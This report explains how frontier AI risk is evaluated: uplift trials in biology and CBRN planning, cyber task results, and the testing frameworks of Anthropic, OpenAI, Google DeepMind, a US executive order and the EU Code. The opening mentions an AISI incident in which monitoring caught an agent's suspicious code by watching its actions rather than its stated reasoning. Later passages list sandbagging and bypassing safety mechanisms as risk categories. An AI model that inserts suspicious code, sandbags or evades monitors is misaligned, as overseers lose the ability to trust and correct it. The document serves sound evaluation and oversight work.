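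In AISI's incident, the maintainer rejected the code without seeing the model's reasoning. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. But the first alert came from AISI's automated security monitoring, which, like the maintainer, relied on the agent's actions and not its explanation. Automated auditors might therefore catch more if some of them saw only a model's actions, though those auditors would miss whatever the reasoning honestly revealed.

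People still do much of the work of deciding what to look for. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. AISI's researchers noticed Opus 5.5's suspicions by reading transcripts themselves, then used the 100 simulated challenges to measure how such suspicions related to attack rates across models.

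## Do test results predict what people could do with a model?

Benchmarks, red teams and automated auditors measure what a model does. In most threat models, the harm also depends on a person, who has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and carry out the work. Researchers have studied this most closely in biology, where models that outscored experts on written tests gave novices little measurable help in finishing a long laboratory project, but helped them a great deal with biology problems that could be solved on a computer.

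### From an answer to a harm

An alarming transcript shows that a model produced dangerous information at least once. It doesn't show whether the user could have found the same information with a search engine, would have understood it, or had the materials to use it. A benchmark score is based on many more answers but doesn't show these things either. In addition, specialists write most benchmark questions, in technical language that a novice wouldn't know to use.

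A low score can mislead too. A model that fails most of a biology exam could still be dangerous if someone lacks only one piece of advice and the model gives that advice well.

### Why the comparison group matters

To measure uplift, researchers compare people who have the model with similar people who don't:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Suppose the school gives 40 pupils the chatbot and asks each for a French essay. The teacher accepts 24 of them, or 60%, as a second-year pupil's own work. The table compares this result with three possible groups of pupils without the chatbot.

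| What the other pupils have | Their success rate | Uplift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen and paper | 10% | 50 points | 6 |
| The internet, without chatbots | 50% | 10 points | 1.2 |
| A rival chatbot | 60% | 0 points | 1 |

The chatbot and the essays are the same in every row. If the school wants to know what chatbots add to the resources pupils already had, it should use the second row. The third row shows only whether this chatbot is worse than one pupils can already get. A red teamer who got a perfect essay from the chatbot couldn't tell which row applied.

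The school should also assign pupils to the groups at random. If pupils chose their own group, those most determined to cheat might all pick the chatbot, and the effect of their determination would look like uplift.

Companies and researchers don't always mean the same thing by "uplift." *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that OpenAI has used the word for the improvement from one model version to the next, which involves no comparison between people.

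### A framework for measuring harmful uplift

Vaccaro and colleagues object that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, so nobody learns whether a user could have done anything with it. Red-team reports also rarely include a baseline showing what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools. This criticism is fair when a company uses red-teaming to estimate risk, but it matters less when the aim is to find out whether a model has a given ability.

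Their framework has three conditions. Some people work with ordinary tools such as web search, the model works alone, and other people work with the model. The second condition shows whether people add anything or merely pass on the model's answers. The main measure is a ratio:

U = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it

If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a warning that the model has given people a new ability, and would scrutinize such cases most closely. But in a small trial, this result can happen by chance. If 5% of people could do the task unaided, there would be a 60% chance that a comparison group of ten included none of them.

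A ratio also doesn't show how many more people become capable. If a model raises the number of capable people per 1,000 from 1 to 5, U is 5, but only four more people are capable. If it raises the number from 300 to 600, U is only 2, but 300 more are capable. Trials should therefore report the success rates as well as the ratio.

Vaccaro and colleagues want these trials to guard mainly against missing a real danger, which they consider worse than a false alarm. A trial that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. They therefore want a developer to set limits on uplift beforehand and show that the uplift falls within them before claiming that a model is safe.

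### What the biology trials found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the developers' safety classifiers. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus.

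Of the participants with the models, 5.2% finished the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The ratio is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models may have reduced people's chances of finishing or more than doubled them. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison would have been if more people had succeeded.

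Benchmarks had suggested a larger effect. On a test of practical virology, a leading model had outscored 94% of expert virologists. Specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would finish. They overestimated both how many novices would finish and how much the models would help.

The participants' records suggest some reasons. For one of the harder tasks, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Two-fifths of the participants who had access to models never uploaded a picture to them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

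Models helped novices much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. The comparison group could use the internet but no AI. Access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

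The 4.16 figure is a ratio of odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The share of correct answers rose about 3.4 times, from about 5% to 17%. CSIS cites a similar result from the UK AI Security Institute, in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 34% of the group with the model would have, and if half had succeeded, about 82% would have with the model.

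On the virology test, novices in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 28% with models and 5% without, while experts who had the internet but no AI scored 22%. But models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On one general biology benchmark, the best model scored 61% and novices with models scored 42%. A benchmark score can therefore overstate what novices will achieve with a model today, but indicate what they could achieve if they trusted it more. Trusting the model would help less in a laboratory, where a wrong answer can waste days of work.

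One of the eight benchmarks showed no benefit from the models, with the internet group scoring 58% and the group with models scoring 53%. Everyone had received the published paper containing the key method, so the models may have had little to add. The trial also had weaknesses. Ten of the participants answered all the written questions, alternating between working with and without models, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for the benchmark that showed no benefit.

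The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests, based on the two trials, that models may help more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. This is plausible, but the trials also differed in their participants and in what counted as success. A trial of novices also can't rule out the review's other suggestion, that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

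### Expert-level answers without measurable uplift

The clearest comparison between expert opinion and uplift comes from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 people with limited training wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used an unreleased model from the start, another used only internet search, and a third began with internet search and revised its plans with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

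The experts also rated the quality of the model's instruction. The table compares these ratings with the trial's result. The trial counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale.

| Field | Instruction rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
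| Nuclear | 26% | No |

An expert who read only the transcripts would have been about equally worried by the chemical and radiological results. Amazon added safeguards for the radiological field before wider release, and a repeat of the test no longer showed material uplift.

The three negative results don't show that the uplift was zero. Uplift counted only if it appeared both when people wrote a new plan and when they revised an old one. In chemistry, the model improved the operational side of revised plans but not their science. Gupta and colleagues also used a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this kind of correction can hide real risks.

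In Anthropic's own trials, the uplift from Claude Opus 4 varied by task. According to Vaccaro and colleagues' review, people scored 2.5 times as high with the model when drafting plans for acquiring biological weapons, and 1.82 times as high on a task about reconstructing a virus. Zhang and colleagues say that the planning result contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4, but that such trials had only about 8 to 10 participants.

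According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the open-weight model Beam scored 52% on the text questions of the virology test, compared with 21% for experts. The company then ran a trial in which ten novices used Beam and ten others used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. No group was limited to ordinary tools. The novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero.

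The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi, but one Kimi user's score of 56 accounts for most of the difference. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift in biology. Beam can't have raised these ten people's scores by much, whatever they would have scored without it, because their scores with it were near zero. But ten people are too few to show what the most successful 5% of novices could do, and a single success may matter more than the average when the possible harm is an epidemic.

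### Single tasks and whole operations

Beam's cyber results depend on whether the task is an individual challenge or a whole operation. The testing company Irregular, working independently of Reflection AI, gave Beam private challenges in finding and exploiting software flaws, attacking networks and evading detection. Beam succeeded in 43% to 60% of attempts, depending on the category. It completed none of the longer scenarios, which required carrying out an operation from beginning to end.

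A developer could report that Beam succeeds about half the time if it counted single tasks, or that it never succeeds if it counted whole operations. To see how both can be true, suppose an operation has five steps, every step has to work, and success on one step doesn't affect the others. The table gives the chance of completing all five.

| Success rate per attempt | One attempt at each step | Up to three attempts at each step |
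|---|---|---|
| 43% | 1.5% | 36% |
| 60% | 8% | 72% |

Retries make a large difference, but an attacker may not get them, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders. The steps of a real attack also depend on one another. A model may lose track of what it learned earlier, or use an early discovery to make several later steps easier.

Neither figure measures uplift, because Beam worked without human help. A skilled attacker could do the steps at which Beam fails most often. If the attacker reliably did three of the five steps, Beam would need to succeed at only two, and the chance of finishing with one attempt at each would rise to between 18% and 36%. The single-task results are therefore more relevant to threats from skilled attackers, and the whole-operation results to threats from novices who leave everything to Beam. To measure how much Beam helps either group, testers would need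 to give the same scenarios to people with and without it.

Reflection AI rated Beam's cyber risk as "Limited", partly because comparable open-weight models performed about as well. The company tested Beam on 40 single-skill challenges and 10 long scenarios. It had not tuned the software around the model for cybersecurity, and it acknowledges that better software could raise Beam's scores materially. This matters more for Beam than for a model the company keeps on its own servers, because anyone can download Beam and run it with better software.

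The result of the laboratory trial also depends on whether success is measured over the whole sequence, a single task or a single step. Hong and colleagues found no benefit from models for the whole core sequence. On one of its three tasks, growing cells, 69% of people with models succeeded against 55% without, and those with models finished about six days earlier on average. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, they found that more people with models than without had completed each step but one.

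So the models seem to have helped people get further without helping more of them finish. With another eight weeks, some of the novices might have finished, or they might have got stuck at the same difficult steps. For a developer, progress on individual steps is more useful as an early warning, while completion of the whole sequence is more useful for estimating how many people could cause harm now.

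### How large, how fast and how realistic?

Few people finish a difficult task with or without a model, so a trial needs many participants to detect a difference. An approximate formula gives the number for each group:

n ≈ (a + b)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

Here p is the success rate without the model and q is the rate with it. For the usual 5% significance level, a is 1.96. The value of b is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.64 for 95% power, where power is the trial's chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size. The table sets p to 6.6%, the success rate of Hong and colleagues' internet group.

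| Effect to detect | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling, to 13.2% | About 320 | About 530 |
| Fivefold increase, to 33% | About 32 | About 53 |

Hong and colleagues had about 76 people per group, enough to detect a fivefold increase but far too few to detect a doubling. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of an effect large enough to worry about. Whether a doubling is acceptable depends on how many people might try and how much harm each could do. For a weapon that could start an epidemic, a fivefold increase seems too high a threshold.

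*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect. At that level, detecting a doubling with 95% power would take about 800 people per group. The stricter level protects against false discoveries, but Vaccaro and colleagues' priorities suit a safety test better.

Large trials are expensive. Hong and colleagues' participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, for a total of about 22,600 paid hours. A trial with 530 people per group would take almost seven times as many hours. Recruitment can also be difficult. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to find their 527 participants. Grading takes scarce expertise too. Their study needed 67 experts to mark the participants' plans, and each plan received at least four separate reviews.

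New models come out faster than researchers can run these trials. Hong and colleagues had to add models partway through their trial, giving participants access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. They published the results in February 2026, about six months after the work ended. The trial is therefore evidence about novices using mid-2025 models, with the AI skills people had at the time.

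The comparison group is also getting harder to maintain. Search engines now include AI answers, which Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues had to keep away from their internet-only groups. Even so, four of the 76 people in Hong and colleagues' internet-only group admitted to using AI tools occasionally. As more people use AI every day, a group without it will resemble real attackers less, although comparisons with it will still show how much AI has added overall.

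Researchers can't ethically ask people to make a weapon, so they use written plans or safer substitute tasks. Experts can estimate whether a plan would work, but nobody may carry it out to check. Hong and colleagues had participants do real laboratory work but did not require them to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing whether results on one safe task predict results on similar ones. Their example of an adequate prediction explains only a quarter of the variation, which leaves a lot of room for error in predicting a real task that nobody can test.

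They also propose using benchmark scores to forecast uplift, so that developers could reserve human trials for spot checks and for cases where the forecast is worrying. This would need many models with both benchmark scores and comparable uplift results. Of the nine public evaluations in their review, four gave no figures for uplift, and the other five used different tasks. Benchmarks on which every model scores near the top would also be of little use as predictors.

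Shared tasks would make the forecasts more practical. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials. Their paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, describes standard task libraries as one emerging solution. If trials used the same tasks and the same kind of participants, researchers could add each new model to an existing series of results instead of designing a new trial.

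## In what order do companies and governments test now?

Uplift trials take months, but companies sometimes have to decide within days. In August 2026, OpenAI made its first judgment of Astra using expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. With so little time, a company relies on rules it wrote earlier about which abilities are dangerous, when to look more closely, and who decides.

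### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four capability thresholds and defines three of them in words. The first covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The second covers models that could stand in for the few specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind. The third covers models with enough responsibility and access to plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

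Only the threshold for automated research contains numbers. Anthropic reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also reaches it if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress, or the company expects it to. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one:

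9 × 9 = 81

These numbers describe the ability itself, not cut-off scores on a test. The policy doesn't set any tests in advance, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

Anthropic began with fixed tests and gave them up in October 2024. It said that predefined tests might miss emerging risks, or might be triggered well before a model had the ability of concern. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. At the same time, Anthropic dropped a rule that set aside 1% of computing power for elicitation, because such specifics could become outdated. It also tested less often, because it had found that a three-month schedule made teams favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones. These lessons deserve some weight because Anthropic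 had tried the alternative, but each change also left more to its discretion.

Anthropic now relies on written arguments rather than cut-off scores. A school that did the same would drop its cut-off of 14 out of 20 and have the head teacher explain why the chatbot can't produce an essay that passes as a pupil's. Teachers could dispute the explanation, but no score would decide whether it was right.

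No particular score triggers deeper expert testing. Anthropic's specialists choose the tests and write a risk report every three to six months. The company publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses much greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final judgement. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. At least 200 employees receive an unredacted copy. Outside review is required if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its public version leaves out important information.

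*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the automated-research threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had written in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. But the rule on outside review applies when a *model* crosses the threshold, so it is unclear whether the November decision triggers it.

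### OpenAI

OpenAI also defines its High and Critical thresholds in words. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says that a model with Critical cyber capability can, given suitable tools and access, find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing it at every stage. A model meets the High threshold for AI research if it would help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes this definition and notes that the framework gives no details of the capability evaluations.

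Only the automated tests have numerical cut-offs, and the safety advisory group can order a deep dive even when a model scores low. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the same group reviews a report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then estimates the remaining risk. The group can only make recommendations, which the company's leadership may reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

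OpenAI also lists research categories, which are possible dangers that it doesn't yet understand well enough to test properly. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* gives autonomous replication, deliberate underperformance on tests and bypassing safety mechanisms as examples. OpenAI is still working out threat models and tests for these categories, which leaves room for exploring, although someone had to name each danger before it could be listed.

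An earlier version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework went further by including a workstream for finding new categories of risk and acknowledging that the existing list was almost certainly incomplete. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* defends treating "unknown unknowns" as a separate category, because people can worry about a danger they haven't identified. It also regrets that OpenAI cut its four risk levels to two, because Low and Medium, though they triggered little, helped people compare models still below High.

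OpenAI may soon change the framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds. OpenAI still used the existing version when it judged Astra to be Critical two weeks later.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The framework defines its capability thresholds, called "critical capability levels", in words, and the wording has become less specific. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, version 2.0 had two cyber thresholds with quantitative benchmarks, and version 3.0 merged them into one shared definition. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, version 3.0 refers to uplift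 in "reference scenarios", whereas the earlier text named particular kinds of help.

Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests to decide when to examine a model more closely. Each test has an alert threshold, a cut-off score meant to warn staff before a model reaches the critical level. But an outsider who reads only the definitions of the critical levels can't tell what score would cause concern.

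In version 2.0, the company promised to update its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, through red-teaming and revised threat models. Under version 3.0, the company may update the safety case if monitoring after release makes this seem necessary, but it no longer guarantees that the safety case will reflect what a red team finds before release.

Version 3.0 is also less clear about who decides, referring only to the "appropriate governance function" where version 2.0 named three councils. It lets the company justify a release partly by arguing that the model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. Anthropic allows the same kind of argument, but requires its board and trust to approve it.

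### Unknown risks in twelve frameworks

In December 2025, SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risk management, published scores for the safety frameworks of twelve developers. Its researchers used 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk reduction, and governance. For each criterion, a framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the practice, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One researcher scored each area, then two others checked the scores for consistency.

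Open-ended red-teaming for unknown risks makes up 20% of the first area. Classifying known risks and modelling how they could cause harm make up 40% each. Open-ended red-teaming is therefore worth only 5% of the total:

0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05

Within this criterion, internal red-teaming counts for 70% and red-teaming by third parties for 30%.

| Company | Internal | Third parties | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
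| Amazon | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| G42, based in Abu Dhabi | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| The other nine, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three of the twelve companies scored above zero, but none of the twelve described a process for finding new categories of risk. Amazon and G42 earned their points for suggesting that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA for saying it might test for "emerging risks".

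This gap is hard to see in the total scores. Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, despite getting a zero for open-ended red-teaming, and full marks there would have raised it only to 39%. Google DeepMind also got a zero, even though it was the only company to cover all four of the risk areas that SaferAI suggested.

The scores measure what companies promise in writing, not what they do, so a company that scores zero may still do open-ended red-teaming regularly. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 paper, but SaferAI gave it no credit because Anthropic's framework didn't mention the practice and the research might have been a one-off.

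The criteria also favour exploring first. SaferAI based them on *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which proposes open-ended red-teaming before measurement, and several people worked on both papers. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework. A critic could reasonably dispute how much the criterion should count, but readers can easily check that the frameworks contain almost no commitments to meet it.

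The assessment covers Anthropic's policy from May 2025. The current version requires Anthropic to explain how it chooses which catastrophic risks to assess, which might earn some credit elsewhere in the assessment. But its red-teaming commitments mostly concern safeguards and methods of auditing a model's behaviour. One goal is for internal testers to become better at getting past the safeguards than all the participants in the company's bug bounty programmes (which pay outsiders for finding ways to do so) combined. That goal is ambitious for safeguard testing, but it doesn't commit anyone to look for unknown abilities.

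Companies have a legal reason to keep their promises vague. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. SaferAI notes that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. A company that promised to search for unknown risks might have to prove that it had searched hard enough, so saying that it "may" search is much safer legally.

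The frameworks also contain few numbers. No framework scored above 25% on defining measurable warning signs for every risk. Anthropic's and OpenAI's scored 25%, and Google DeepMind's scored 10%.

### A classified benchmark in the United States

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework through which developers could have their models assessed (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The benchmarking process had to include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer that takes part in the framework gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies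 that run critical infrastructure.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems, consults other officials and then decides which models qualify. The order forbids using these provisions to require a licence for new models.

Secrecy has advantages for a cyber benchmark. Publishing a realistic test might reveal security flaws that attackers don't know about, or which systems the government thinks are vulnerable. Developers also can't train their models on questions they have never seen. If the threshold is secret as well, a company can't easily adjust a model to score just below it.

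The case for speed is that a model can become dangerous before a slower process finishes. The NSA already has staff who can work with classified material, and its director can decide without waiting for an outside panel. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the review period may help agencies find vulnerabilities and routes to abuse before a model's public release.

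The main objection is that the same agency sets the standard and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outside expert to catch mistakes. The order tells the agencies to determine the threshold, then says that the NSA director makes "such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold, judging each model, or both. On any of these readings, the NSA is involved in both tasks because it is one of the agencies developing the process.

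The threshold could be wrong without anyone noticing. If it is too high, dangerous models will reach trusted partners without an early government review. If it is too low, the government will get early access to models that don't need special treatment. Outsiders also couldn't tell if the NSA later moved the threshold, whereas they could see that Google DeepMind had removed the "2x" from one of its own.

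The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money, and government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation acknowledges that adding another assessor would take time and resources. An outside check of this kind need not be public. However, the centres work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

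In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Rosen and O'Brien collect further criticisms from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Theo Bearman objects that the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not qualify. He also doubts that government evaluators can keep up with new models on their own, and warns that outside testers have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short time companies allow them. O'Brien wants the NSA to include models that companies plan to use only internally, since these are often the most capable.

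Developers can also decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service lists this as a possible gap, along with narrow criteria and a review that is too short. But developers may not feel entirely free to refuse. The service also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

The agencies finished the framework on time, but the public has learned little about it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported on 3 August that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are secret. The framework itself is not classified, but the White House had not published it and would not say what was in it or when companies would start using it.

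### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explicitly calls for open-ended testing. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have done so. The Code's chapter on safety and security covers "systemic risks", which include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation.

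Signatories must evaluate their models with methods suited to each risk. The Code gives benchmarks, red-teaming and studies of human uplift as examples, and developers can choose among them. But the evaluations must include "open-ended testing of the model" to identify "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". A developer that ran only benchmarks would not meet this requirement.

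The requirement's stated purpose is to improve understanding of "the systemic risk", meaning one that the developer has already identified. In the French essay example, the teacher would have to look for surprising ways the chatbot could help pupils cheat on essays. She might discover the forged sick notes while doing so, but the rule wouldn't clearly require her to look for them. Developers have a separate duty to identify risks, which they can largely fulfil by studying existing information about their own and similar models.

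The Code also requires each developer that signs it to define its own tiers for each risk in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based mainly on what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the current model has not reached. The developer explains in its framework how it will use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable. It then gives the framework to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator can examine the standard as well as the result.

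### Where each regime fits

| Regime | Fixed before testing | What leads to closer testing | Nearest order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Thresholds, mostly in words | Staff judgement, for a regular report or a much more capable model | Threshold-first |
| OpenAI | Thresholds in words, and cut-off scores | Test scores or the advisory group's concerns | Threshold-first, then screening |
| Google DeepMind | Thresholds in words, and alert thresholds | An early-warning test | Threshold-first, then screening |
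| Executive Order 14409 | A classified benchmark and threshold | The NSA director's designation | Screen-first |
| EU Code of Practice | Measurable risk tiers | Open-ended testing is compulsory for identified risks | Threshold-first, with exploring during the tests |

Anthropic is the hardest to classify. It writes its thresholds first, but its staff can explore a model before choosing any tests, and what they find can shape the whole argument about risk. The policy would also allow them to run a few familiar benchmarks and explore very little.

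The executive order comes closest to pure screening, because a benchmark identifies the models that the government wants to see early. The order doesn't say what officials should do with a model during those 30 days. They could have experts probe it freely, run more benchmarks, or mainly use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

None of the five regimes requires a developer to explore a model freely before anyone sets a threshold. OpenAI's earlier workstream for new categories of risk came closer to this than its current framework does. Of the five, only the EU Code requires open-ended testing, and the developer still names the risks and defines the tiers first.
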